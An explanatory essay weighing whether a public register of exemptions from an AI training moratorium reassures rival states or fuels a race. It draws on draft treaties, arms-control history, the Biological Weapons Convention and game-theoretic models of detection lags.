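# Whether publishing exemptions from an AI training moratorium reassures rivals or speeds up the race

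## What a published exemption is and why its effect is disputed

An AI training moratorium halts the training of models above a stated limit, either by agreement between states or by law. Some proposals allow exemptions, which give a named developer official permission for a training run that the moratorium would otherwise forbid. A public register lists these exemptions for anyone to read, including the states and firms that compete with the developer.

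The list's effect on those competitors is open to dispute. A state that can see what its rival has permitted may worry less about secret projects and keep to the halt. Or it may learn from the list that its rival is about to pull ahead, and then ask for an equal exemption or start training in secret. The effect matters because rivals are unlikely to keep to a halt once they stop believing that the others are doing so.

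### Training runs and the limits on them

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and training is the computation that adjusts them until the model performs well. A frontier training run produces a model at or beyond the highest level of capability so far, and it takes thousands of specialised chips. A run's size is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single piece of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper on how to build a "pause button" for AI training, treats the total number of these operations as a key determinant of what a model can do.

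*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants AI development halted. The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (a one followed by 24 zeros), require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, need around a week to reach 10²² FLOP, and a cluster of 100,000 could pass 10²⁴ in under three hours. The upper limit is a little below what it took to train strong models of 2025. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4×10²⁴ FLOP.

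Scher and colleagues would rather limit capabilities directly, but they count training operations as a proxy because nobody can predict with confidence what a model will be able to do before training it. On the trend they cite, the number of operations needed for a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year, so a run of 10²⁴ operations two years from now would produce a model as capable as a run of 9×10²⁴ would today. They would therefore also restrict research into better training methods and let the treaty's technical body change the thresholds.

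The draft allows "carveouts" for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that the head of the technical body considers safe, and some of these may exceed the 10²⁴ limit. The exemptions for cars and medicine are meant to keep the benefits of AI. Safety research is exempted for a different reason. Scher and colleagues want the halt to last until, among other things, researchers have a years-long record of solving alignment problems, meaning the problems of making AI systems reliably pursue the aims their developers intend, and some of that research probably needs large models. But a large training run for safety research also leaves someone in possession of a large model.

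A permission would also give a project legal protection from other parties. Under the draft, development that breaks the limits without authorisation counts as an attempt to build artificial superintelligence, defined there as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Other parties may respond to such an attempt with sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes.

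### Publishing, telling and checking

Publishing a list of exemptions, giving the same information to another government in confidence, and verifying that the information is true are separate acts, and a state can do any one of them without the others. For example, it can post its exemptions on a website without letting anyone into the data centre, or give a rival's officials the training code without publishing anything. Verification covers both truth and completeness. Inspectors who confirm that a declared run is what the developer claims still have to establish that there are no undeclared runs elsewhere, which is much harder.

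The best-known American proposal for a registry relies on confidential disclosure. Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023), in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, would require developers to register models near or above the level of GPT-4 with a secure government office. Developers would describe each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, and using an unregistered model would be illegal. The public would not see the commercial details. The paper contrasts this with the draft EU AI Act of the time, which provided for a public database, and defends secrecy as a protection for trade secrets. The proposal includes penalties for deceptive disclosures but no inspectors. The registry would contain no exemptions, because it lists models and is not tied to a moratorium.

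Scher and colleagues propose confidential disclosure and verification, with little publication. Before starting any run above 10²² FLOP, a party must report it to the technical body and submit all the code and data, along with an estimate of the total computation. The body passes everything it receives to the United States and China, and on-site inspectors from both countries must approve the run in writing. The head of the body may release detailed information to the public if that seems necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. The article that creates the carveouts does not require anyone to publish them. By contrast, a party that uses force against a forbidden project must issue a public statement naming the activities and assets it has targeted.

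Under this draft, Washington and Beijing would know far more about a permitted run than they could learn from any register, and either could veto it. Publication would give new information only to other governments, firms and the public. The dispute over registers matters more where a rival has no inspector and no veto, as when one country adopts a moratorium by its own law.

### One entry and its readers

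An invented entry makes the dispute concrete:

> State A permits Developer X one safety-research run of 5×10²⁶ operations over 90 days, starting on 1 March.

This run is 500 times the limit in the MIRI draft. To finish it by 29 May, Developer X would need about 65,000 H100 chips running at their theoretical peak, or about 130,000 at half of peak, which is closer to what developers get in practice.

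State B, the rival, reads the entry for signs of advantage or cheating. Most of what it wants to know is missing: whether this is State A's only run, whether "safety research" is an honest description, what the model will be able to do, and who will be able to use it in June. The number of operations is only a rough guide to the model's capabilities. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that assessments of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments can therefore draw different conclusions about the balance of power from the same figure.

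Competing firms want to know how far ahead the run will put Developer X and how to get an exemption themselves. Investors want to know whether Developer X will own a model that the moratorium stops everyone else from building, which would be worth a great deal of money whatever the run's stated purpose. Members of the public want to know whether the run is dangerous and whether the government is keeping its own rule. Hadfield and colleagues complained in 2023 that the public had no way to learn who was building more powerful models, and an entry like this one would provide at least that information.

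### The two predictions

Both predictions concern what State B does after reading the entry, and both should be judged against what State B would do if the same exemption were granted without being published. If State B is alarmed that Developer X is training a very large model, the cause may be the training run itself rather than the register entry. Even without a register, State B might well see an enormous facility at work and have to guess why, since Scher and colleagues note that data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents are generally visible to satellites.

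The reassurance prediction is that reading the entry will lower State B's estimate of the chance that State A is racing or cheating. The estimate must fall by enough that State B keeps to a moratorium it would otherwise have broken or prepared to break. Evidence for this would be State B calling off preparations after publication, for example by leaving a reserve cluster unbuilt or agreeing to extend the halt, with its officials citing the entry as a reason in internal papers or later accounts. A friendly press release would not count, nor would a fall in suspicion that leaves State B's conduct unchanged. If State B will stay in the moratorium only while it puts the chance of cheating below 25%, a drop from 60% to 40% would not be enough to keep it in.

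The acceleration prediction is that State B, after reading the entry, will train more, sooner or more secretly than it otherwise would have. It might demand a matching exemption and cite Developer X's 5×10²⁶ operations as the precedent. It might buy chips and power ahead of schedule, which is legal and fairly visible. Or it might begin a covert run, meaning an undeclared, unauthorized run above the limit. A covert run would be the strongest evidence for the prediction but also the hardest to find, so seeing no visible reaction after publication is only weak evidence that State B has not accelerated.

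Hardly anyone has argued either prediction about exemption registers specifically. Both are mostly inferred from general work on transparency, arms races and trust. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, is one of the closer starting points. It models two states that each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause, and describes several possible situations, depending on how large the states think the catastrophe would be, how much the winner gains and how far apart the two states are. In the situation called Trust, both states prefer a joint pause to a joint race, but each fears pausing while the other races on to a risky victory. State B's choice then depends on what it believes about State A, so a credible register might help. In Preemption, both states race because they fear being overtaken more than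 they fear catastrophe, and evidence of State A's restraint would not change State B's choice.

The same literature also supports the opposing prediction. Roussel and colleagues cite earlier theoretical work in which knowing too much about a rival's progress makes disaster more likely, because competitors then skimp on safety. Rendall and colleagues name two dangers, uncertainty about the balance of power and fear that it is shifting. The register's entry for Developer X might reduce the first and increase the second.

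### The position in December 2026

As of early December 2026, no state has imposed a moratorium on frontier training and no treaty provides for one. There is therefore no exemption procedure and no public register of exemptions whose effects anyone could measure.

The closest thing to a moratorium in a legislature is the American Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House version would forbid training, modifying or fine-tuning systems at or above 10²⁵ operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and safety rules in place. The run in the invented entry is 50 times that size. The department's head would adjust the threshold every year, and individuals who recklessly broke certain provisions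 could face up to 20 years in prison. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, mentions neither exempted runs nor a register. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment once the pause ended, but this differs from permission to train a model during the pause. Perrigo's *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that British lawmakers also have a bill against superintelligence.

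Both American bills are in committee. The November elections improved their chances, though perhaps not by enough. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, counts at least 250 Democrats in the next House and 56 in the next Senate. President Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Some AI company heads now favour slowing down by law, but Anthropic's Dario Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Anthropic is nevertheless delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, though UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that its smaller research runs are continuing.

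International moratorium agreements exist only as drafts. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium two years before the MIRI text, modelled on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. The MIRI text says that the political will for its agreement does not exist, and it sketches a gradual path to it, in which the United States and China would first exchange confidential reports on their most consequential systems and notify each other before major training runs. Those notices would contain much the same information as the invented entry, but each would go to one government instead of the whole world. The two countries have not got that far. Their new dialogue on superintelligence, as described in November in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), covers testing practices and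 a channel for reporting serious incidents, with no mention of a limit on training.

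## The case for reassurance and what it assumes

The argument that a public register would calm State B rests on an old idea in international relations. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, pointed out that many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. For example, Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy that large could also raid coasts and cut off colonies, whatever Britain intended. This problem, known as the security dilemma, can push two governments into an arms race even if both would be content with things as they are, because neither can be sure that the other is content.

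A large training run could have the same effect. State A might train a model to study safety or to defend its own networks, and State B would still face a rival with a more powerful model. If State B races only out of fear, information that reduces the fear should help to keep it in the moratorium. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Each state would rather keep to the moratorium than race, provided that the other keeps to it too.
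2. Doubt about the other side is what stops them.
3. State B believes the register, and its doubt falls as a result.
4. If State A does cheat, State B will find out while it still has time to respond.

### When restraint pays

A small game shows what the first two premises require. Each state chooses between restraint and racing without seeing the other's choice. State B's payoffs are below, and State A's are the mirror image.

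| | State A restrains | State A races |
|---|---|---|
| State B restrains | 4 | 0 |
| State B races | 3 | 2 |

Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt, after a story of Rousseau's that Jervis retells. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they catch a stag and eat well, but if one of them runs after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Each player most wants everyone to show restraint and least wants to hold back while a rival races.

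Let p be the probability, in State B's view, that State A will restrain itself. Restraint is worth 4p to State B, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Restraint is at least as good as racing only if 4p is at least 2 + p, so p must be at least 2/3. At 60% confidence State B races, since restraint is worth 2.4 and racing 2.6, even though it would much prefer that neither side raced. At 70% it restrains, so a register that raised its confidence from 60% to 70% would save the moratorium.

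If the 3 is changed to a 5, racing against a restrained rival becomes the best outcome of all. Racing is then worth 2 + 3p, which is more than the 4p from restraint at every possible value of p. This is the prisoner's dilemma. State B races even if it is certain that State A will not, so no disclosure helps.

People disagree about which game describes AI. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) start from the view they oppose, that the first state to build artificial general intelligence (AI at least as good as the best humans at every kind of thinking) could dominate all the others. On that view the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which a state gets 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for mutual racing and 0 for restraint against a racer. They lower the payoff for mutual racing to 1, because racing makes war and loss of control over AI more likely. They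 also lower the payoff for racing alone to 3, because a lead may not bring domination, and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

With their revised numbers, however, reassurance can achieve almost nothing. Racing alone is now worth the same as mutual restraint, and racing is still better if the rival races. State B would therefore be indifferent if it were certain of State A's restraint, and would race if it had any doubt. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask readers not to rely on the exact figures, but this result depends only on the order of the payoffs. A register can matter only if racing against a restrained rival is worth less than mutual restraint. If it were worth 2 in their table, State B would need to be only 50% confident of State A's restraint.

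The paper also mentions, but leaves out of its table, that human extinction may be much worse than a rival's victory. A government that fully accepted this would restrain itself whatever State A did, so it would not need reassuring. The register can therefore change the decision only for governments that fear a race enough to want mutual restraint, but also fear losing enough to race when in doubt.

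Governments may also fail to notice that mutual restraint is an option. Jervis cites a 1903 British army memorandum on building a railway towards the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum compared Britain building alone, Russia building alone and both building, and recommended building without mentioning the possibility that neither would.

### How much a tidy list should change State B's mind

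Suppose that State B does prefer mutual restraint, with the payoffs in the table above, and that it puts the chance of a covert run by State A at 40%. It will hold back only if that chance is 33% or lower. State A then publishes a plausible list of exemptions. Assume that honest states publish such a list 95% of the time and cheating states 90% of the time, since a cheating state can list its permitted runs and leave out the covert one.

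Out of 1,000 such rivals, 400 would be cheating, and 360 of those would publish a tidy list. Of the 600 honest states, 570 would publish one too. Cheats therefore account for 360 of the 930 tidy lists, so by Bayes' rule, State B's belief in a covert run should fall from 40% to about 39%. That drop is too small to change its decision, so State B races.

Next, State A admits inspectors, who would catch half of all cheats and never accuse an honest state. They find nothing. Such an inspection would clear 180 of the 360 cheats and all 570 honest states, so the belief drops to 24% and State B stays in the moratorium. The list contributed very little to this, since inspection alone would have brought the belief down to 25%.

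All of this assumes that cheats publish nearly as readily as honest states. For the list alone to bring State B below 33%, cheats would have to fail to publish one about 29% of the time. A defender of registers could call this realistic, because a signed list gives whistleblowers and satellite analysts claims to check, and a government with something to hide may prefer not to sign. That may be true, but the reassurance then depends on how well whistleblowers and satellite analysts can detect a false list.

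State B learns more from a missing list than from a published one. In the example, 40 of the 70 states that fail to publish a tidy list are cheats, so State B should raise its estimate of the chance of a covert run to 57% when a state fails to publish one. A register might therefore do more to expose cheats than to clear honest states, as long as nearly all honest states publish.

The list is also more useful when State B is worried about something it can already see. If satellites show a huge new data centre in State A, an entry naming the site and the training run explains what the building is for, and State B can compare that explanation with the building's size and power supply. The list helps much less when State B is worried about a site it has not found.

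Persuading State B can also harm State B. Jervis notes that British leaders in the 1930s treated Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances, partly because of what they believed had caused the First World War. If State B trusted a register while State A was cheating, State B would get the payoff of 0. Even accurate disclosure can do harm. In *Transparency and Strategic Stability*, Acton (2012) warned that more openness about nuclear weapons could cause an arms build-up, and complained that few people in the disarmament debate ask whether transparency is desirable.

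### Signals that a cheat would not send

A tidy list of exemptions is weak evidence of trustworthiness because a cheating state can publish one as easily as an honest state can. The central result of Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) is that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are willing to take bigger risks for cooperation than untrustworthy states are. An action that only a trustworthy state would risk is a costly signal, and a rival has good reason to believe it.

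*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) sets out a version of Kydd's model in which two players meet twice. Each player is either benign or hostile, and knows its own type but not the other's. A benign player gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 1 from exploiting a cooperative partner, while a hostile player gets 1 from mutual cooperation and 2 from exploitation. Both types get 0 if neither player cooperates and lose 1 if they are exploited.

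The two meetings are the same game, but the stakes can differ. If the stakes in the first meeting are tiny, a hostile player will cooperate to win trust and cheat later, when there is more to gain. If they are very large, even a benign player will be too frightened to cooperate. In a range between these, benign players cooperate and hostile ones do not, so cooperating reveals a player's type. Kydd argued that such a range exists however little the two sides trust each other at the start.

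Yoder and Haynes tested this on 321 people, almost all of them undergraduates, who played repeatedly for sums of up to a dollar or two a round. A computer paired the players and told them the chance that their partner was benign (one third, one half or two thirds). Costly signals worked better than cheap ones. At the lowest first-round stakes, fewer than 60% of those who cooperated were benign, compared with nearly 85% at the highest. Benign pairs were most likely to end up cooperating when the first stakes were intermediate, as Kydd predicted.

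But the students cooperated much less than the theory predicted. When the starting chance of a benign partner was one third, 60–80% of benign pairs ended in conflict, even at intermediate stakes. The experiment used conditions that favoured cooperation, so the result counts against the more optimistic reading of Kydd. Students playing for small sums are a poor stand-in for a national security council, though, and it isn't obvious whether a council would cooperate more or less.

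For a moratorium, the theory suggests looking for steps that only an honest government could accept. State A could leave a reserve cluster unbuilt or give up a run that has already been exempted. An honest state would lose some insurance or research, while a cheat would lose part of its means of cheating. State A would give up very little by posting the entry on a website. Jervis also recommends breaking a large transaction into small ones, so that each side can see how the other behaved before it risks more. For instance, Developer X's 90-day run could go ahead in three stages, with an inspection before each.

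### What "safety research" leaves open

State B might accept that the register is complete and still distrust the stated purpose of a training run. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) offers a way to analyze this problem. It classifies 24 weapons technologies by how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses, and by how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use them. Wide use matters because an inspector who comes to check one thing will also see many others.

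Vaynman and Volpe expect arms control to fail when a technology is widespread and its military and civilian uses look alike. They call this combination the "dead zone". Cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and space technology since 1970 all fall into it. Across these five cases they found one arms control agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which they consider flawed because of its verification problems.

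Long-range rockets show how much arms control depends on telling weapons apart from other uses of the same technology. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed freezing their missile forces, but Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch facilities. The Americans therefore asked to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos and the space rockets had become larger and visibly different. American intelligence could distinguish them from a distance, the United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits.

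Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to be in the dead zone. This is a forecast, because AI was not one of their 24 cases, and it concerns limits on military uses of AI. A moratorium with a flat limit on computation avoids part of the problem, because it forbids any run above 10²⁴ operations, whatever its purpose. State B only has to estimate how large the run is. Once State A exempts safety research, however, purpose matters again, and State B has to work out what Developer X is doing inside the building.

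Rivals would struggle to confirm that a run was for safety research, even if it was honestly labelled. It would use the same chips, much the same code and the same kind of data centre as a run meant to produce the strongest possible model, and the finished model could be put to a new use very quickly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report a common argument that alignment researchers need to study highly capable models because results from weaker ones may not carry over. If so, the better the scientific case for an exemption, the more capable the resulting model is likely to be.

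Nuclear power is an encouraging comparison. A plant that enriches uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs, yet many states accepted intrusive inspections under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Vaynman and Volpe attribute this to the isolation of nuclear plants from the rest of the economy, which limits what else inspectors can learn. They cite records of private talks in which West German officials worried about industrial espionage but recognised that inspections would let the Soviet Union confirm that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb, and so reduce the Soviet incentive to attack. The officials deciding whether to accept inspections were therefore making something close to the reassurance argument. However, the records don't show whether the Soviet Union was in fact reassured, and the officials expected the benefit to come from inspectors on the site.

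### Having time to respond

In the game, State B's fear comes from the 0 it gets if it restrains itself while State A races. Jervis observed that a state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what the other side does instead of acting on the first ambiguous sign of danger. If an early warning let State B recover enough ground to turn the 0 into a 1, the confidence it needs would fall from 2/3 to 1/2. At its original 60% confidence, it would then keep to the moratorium without having changed its mind about State A.

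Prompt warning could therefore achieve what the list could not, but the register provides it only for runs that State A chooses to list. How soon covert runs are detected depends on inspectors and intelligence agencies. Even for listed runs, the notice may be too short to help. If State B first reads of Developer X's run on 1 March and has no large cluster of its own, it would struggle to assemble 130,000 chips and train a comparable model by 29 May. Notice six months before the run starts would help more.

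How much time State B needs depends on how much advantage a short lead gives. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a state slightly behind may be hard to dominate, and that it could catch up by stealing the leader's model. They concede that the gap could widen quickly if AI systems start speeding up AI research. Governments can disagree about this even with the same facts. Jervis recalls that when American officials debated a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, its opponents thought the United States could safely let the Soviet Union get ahead for a while, while its supporters thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly end in catastrophe.

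### Permitted work under the Biological Weapons Convention

Permitted and forbidden work also look alike under the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. It bans biological weapons but lets states keep dangerous microbes for protective and other peaceful purposes, so a laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine. The treaty has no inspectors. Instead, to reduce "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions", its members agreed in 1986 to exchange annual declarations about their laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease. They later added forms for biodefence programmes, past weapons programmes and vaccine factories.

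The declarations have not worked well. *BWC confidence-building measures*, by Shearer, Potter and colleagues, draws on interviews with 53 diplomats and independent experts and concludes that the declarations have made no meaningful difference to confidence in compliance. They are not legally binding, and until 2021 fewer than half of the members submitted one in any given year. Only 31 of the 104 submitted in 2023 are public. Experts doubt that the declarations are complete or accurate, and the treaty has no staff assigned to analyse them. Participation has since improved, to 113 declarations in 2024, according to CBW Events (2025), which reports on the treaty's meetings.

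The declarations are also slow. According to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *How to submit*, each one covers the previous calendar year and is due by 15 April, so work that began in January 2025 did not have to be declared until April 2026. On that timetable, Developer X's run would have ended most of a year before State B read about it.

Low participation also makes a missing list, the one strong signal in the Bayesian example, nearly uninformative. If honest states publish a list only 50% of the time and cheats 45%, a missing list should raise State B's suspicion from 40% to just 42%.

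The Soviet Union was a founding member of the treaty and broke it on an enormous scale. From the early 1970s it expanded its weapons programme under the cover of Biopreparat, a nominally civilian pharmaceutical organisation that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the authorities blamed bad meat. The treaty dates from 1972, but its members began exchanging declarations only in 1987. Moscow took part and left the weapons programme out. Western governments learned the programme's true extent from Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist who defected to Britain in 1989, and President Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992.

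One detail of the Soviet case also complicates the theory of costly signals. In 1969 President Nixon publicly renounced biological weapons, and the United States then destroyed its stockpile, going much further than publishing a list. Ken Alibek, who became Biopreparat's deputy head and later emigrated to the United States, wrote that he and his colleagues didn't believe it and assumed the American programme had gone into hiding. Destroying the stockpile was a costly signal only if it really happened and nothing replaced it, and no Soviet inspector could confirm either.

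The United States caused a different problem by leaving some of its research on germ weapons out of its annual declarations. On 4 September 2001 the New York Times revealed that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb, that a Pentagon agency had assembled a small germ factory in Nevada from commercial equipment, and that the Pentagon planned to reproduce a strain of anthrax thought to resist vaccines. Officials said the projects were defensive and legal, since protecting people against a weapon requires understanding it. Critics, including former officials, replied that the United States would have been alarmed to find another country doing the same. The timing made the problem worse, because in July the Bush administration had rejected a draft agreement that would have added mandatory declarations and visits to the treaty.

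It is hard to say how much lasting damage the revelations did, because the attacks of 11 September and the anthrax letters followed within weeks. There is no public evidence that another state started a weapons programme because of them. The revelations do show that a state can leave permitted work off its list to keep it secret, so discovering an omission does not prove cheating. Even if Washington had declared the projects in advance, other governments would still have had to decide whether building a copy of a bomb was a defensive experiment.

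The treaty's members now treat the two tasks separately. Their current working group's mandate lists transparency under one heading and compliance and verification under another, according to the text reproduced by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR, 2026). The group was due to meet again in August 2026, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

An AI register would be much easier for outsiders to check than these declarations. Microbes are invisible and a small laboratory can grow them, but a covert training run as large as Developer X's would need about 130,000 chips for 90 days, in buildings that satellites can see, so outsiders would have a reasonable chance of noticing an omission. This advantage may shrink quite fast. If training keeps getting more efficient at the rate that Scher and colleagues cite, an equally capable model would take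 about 14,000 chips after two years and fewer than 5,000 after three. By then the covert run would fit into a data centre smaller than those they expect satellites to detect.

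## How faster news of a rival's restraint changes the decision to stop

Even if State B would believe that State A had stopped training, it cannot respond until it hears the news. The detection lag is the time it takes one side to learn that the other's behaviour has changed. A shorter lag usually makes restraint easier, but the economists Drew Fudenberg of MIT and Andrew Koh of Columbia have found conditions in which faster news makes restraint harder.

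This analysis comes from two working papers, which are theoretical and contain no data. The papers model profit-seeking companies, although Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

### Two firms and a shared disaster

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that each advance their technology at the same constant speed until they choose to stop permanently. Each firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While either firm is still advancing, a disaster could at any moment end both firms' profits for good. The risk depends only on how advanced the leading firm's technology is. Because the risk comes from developing the technology, not from using it, the danger ends once both firms have stopped, and they keep earning profits from what they have built.

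If a firm's rival has already stopped, the firm can raise its profits by continuing, but it risks a disaster in which it loses everything. It gains by continuing as long as the proportional growth rate of its profits exceeds the hazard rate, which is the chance of disaster per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. Fudenberg and Koh assume that the hazard rate eventually overtakes the growth rate. The ceiling is the level of technology at which this happens for a firm whose rival has stopped at the same level.

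### Why instant news puts a ceiling on the race

Suppose both firms reach the ceiling and each sees the other's moves immediately. If Firm 1 stops, Firm 2 will stop too, because the extra profit from continuing alone no longer outweighs the risk. Firm 1 can predict this, so it knows that stopping will lead to a safe future with the two firms level. If it continues, its best outcome is to pull ahead while Firm 2 stands still, and for the same reason that is worth less than stopping. Both firms therefore stop at or before the ceiling. With three or more firms, the same reasoning works backwards from the last firm that hasn't stopped.

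The risk of disaster at the ceiling may be very high. If another year of development would raise profits by 50%, a firm that cares only about profit will continue until the hazard rate reaches 0.5 a year, or about a 39% chance of disaster within the year. Competition also raises the ceiling. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, two firms share a prize that grows with their technology. If each always gets half, they stop when the hazard rate reaches 0.3. If the more advanced firm gets a larger share, they can go on until it reaches 0.8. Both would do better to stop sooner, but each ignores the harm its own progress does to the other.

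### When the news is late

Fudenberg and Koh then add a detection lag. After a firm stops, its rival hears about it at rate ω, so the average lag is 1/ω. The news is never false, but a firm that has heard nothing can't tell whether its rival is still racing or has stopped and the news hasn't arrived yet.

The firm that stops first has a bad time during the lag. Its technology stands still, its rival's progress eats into its profits, and the danger continues. To see when stopping first is worth it, Fudenberg and Koh look at a race that has already reached its ceiling, with a constant hazard rate. Each firm now wants to stop if the other does too, much as in the assurance game. Against a rival that will race until it hears the news, stopping first pays only if ω is greater than

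rα / (λ − α + β)

where

- r is the discount rate, meaning how quickly the firm loses interest in profits as they recede into the future;
- α is the rate at which a firm's profit grows as its own technology advances;
- β is the rate at which its profit shrinks as its rival's technology advances;
- λ is the hazard rate.

In the worked example, r = 0.1, λ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25. The threshold is then 0.05/0.75 = 1/15, which corresponds to an average lag of 15 time units.

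At a hazard rate of 1, a race that nobody stops ends in disaster after one time unit on average, so news with an average lag of 15 time units arrives before the disaster only one time in 16. Stopping first can still be worthwhile because the possible gain is much larger than the possible loss. In multiples of a firm's current profit per time unit, racing forever is worth 1.18, stopping alone beside a rival that never stops is worth 0.74, and both firms stopping now is worth 10 to each. A firm that stops first therefore risks losing 0.44 for a small chance of gaining nearly 9.

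Faster profit growth raises the threshold, because a firm gets that growth only while it races. Impatience also raises it, because the benefit of a joint stop lies in the future. A higher hazard rate and greater damage from the rival's progress both lower the threshold. They reduce the value of stopping first, but they reduce the value of racing more, because a race continues until disaster, whereas a firm that stops first is exposed only until its rival learns of the stop.

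If news takes longer than the threshold to arrive, racing forever is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm can do better by changing its own plan while the other's stays the same. Disaster is then certain eventually. But stopping together can also be an equilibrium. Suppose the average lag is 20. If Firm 1 expects Firm 2 to race until it hears that Firm 1 has stopped, stopping first is worth 1.07 to Firm 1, compared with 1.18 for racing. If Firm 1 instead expects Firm 2 to stop today, stopping today is worth 10, compared with only 2.3 for racing until the news arrives. Two firms that each expect a joint stop will therefore both stop, even though neither will see proof of it for a long time. A moratorium with a fixed start date might create that expectation without any register.

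If news travels faster than the threshold, every equilibrium in this example ends with both firms stopping. They may still delay, because each would rather stop second. With an average lag of 1, a firm whose rival has just stopped has an expected payoff of 6.9, while the rival that stopped first has an expected payoff of 4.7. As the lag shortens, firms gain less by waiting, and the expected overshoot beyond the ceiling shrinks towards zero.

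### When each side doubts the other

So far each firm has known that the other is rational. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each might face a rival that will never stop. They measure trust by the odds that the rival is rational, so odds of 0.09 mean about an 8% chance that it is.

The table shows the value of each choice to a rational firm at those odds, using their formulas and the same numbers as before. A firm that expects a rational rival to stop now chooses between "stop together" and "wait for proof." A firm that expects even a rational rival to race until it hears of a stop chooses between "stop first" and "race forever."

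| Average lag | Stop together | Wait for proof | Stop first | Race forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.51 | 1.42 | 0.86 | 1.18 |
| 1 | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 0.5 | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 |

If news that a rival has stopped arrives with an average lag of 4, stopping together is better for a firm than waiting for proof of the rival's stop, so a joint stop can hold. With a lag of 1, a joint stop can't hold, because proof would come quickly and a firm loses little by racing until it arrives. Waiting also keeps the firm from stopping while its rival races on. But a rational rival reasons the same way, so neither firm stops and no proof comes. Stopping first is also worse than racing, and every equilibrium ends in disaster. With a lag of 0.5, a rational rival would follow so quickly that stopping first becomes slightly better than racing.

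At odds of 0.09, joint stopping fails once the rate of news about a rival's restraint exceeds about 0.43, an average lag of 2.3. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the rate exceeds about 1.79, an average lag of 0.56. A modest improvement in transparency can therefore end joint stopping where it had worked, while a much larger improvement is needed to make stopping first worthwhile.

If trust is low enough, no amount of transparency helps. A firm that stops first loses 0.44 if its rival never stops. If the rival is rational, the firm gains at most 8.8, and only if the news is instant. For stopping first to be worthwhile, the odds that the rival is rational must be at least 0.44/8.8, or about 0.05, a probability of just under 5%. Below that, both firms always race to disaster.

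Even past the second threshold, two rational firms may still race forever. Fudenberg and Koh prove an upper limit on the chance of this. At odds of 0.09 and a lag of 0.5, the limit is about 90%, and with instant news it is still 30%. These are worst cases, and there are also equilibria in which one firm stops and the other follows.

A government that saw only an 8% chance that the other side is rational would probably not have joined a moratorium. In this example, faster news can remove every way of stopping only when that chance is between about 7% and 12%. Above that range, as news gets faster, stopping first becomes worthwhile before joint stopping fails.

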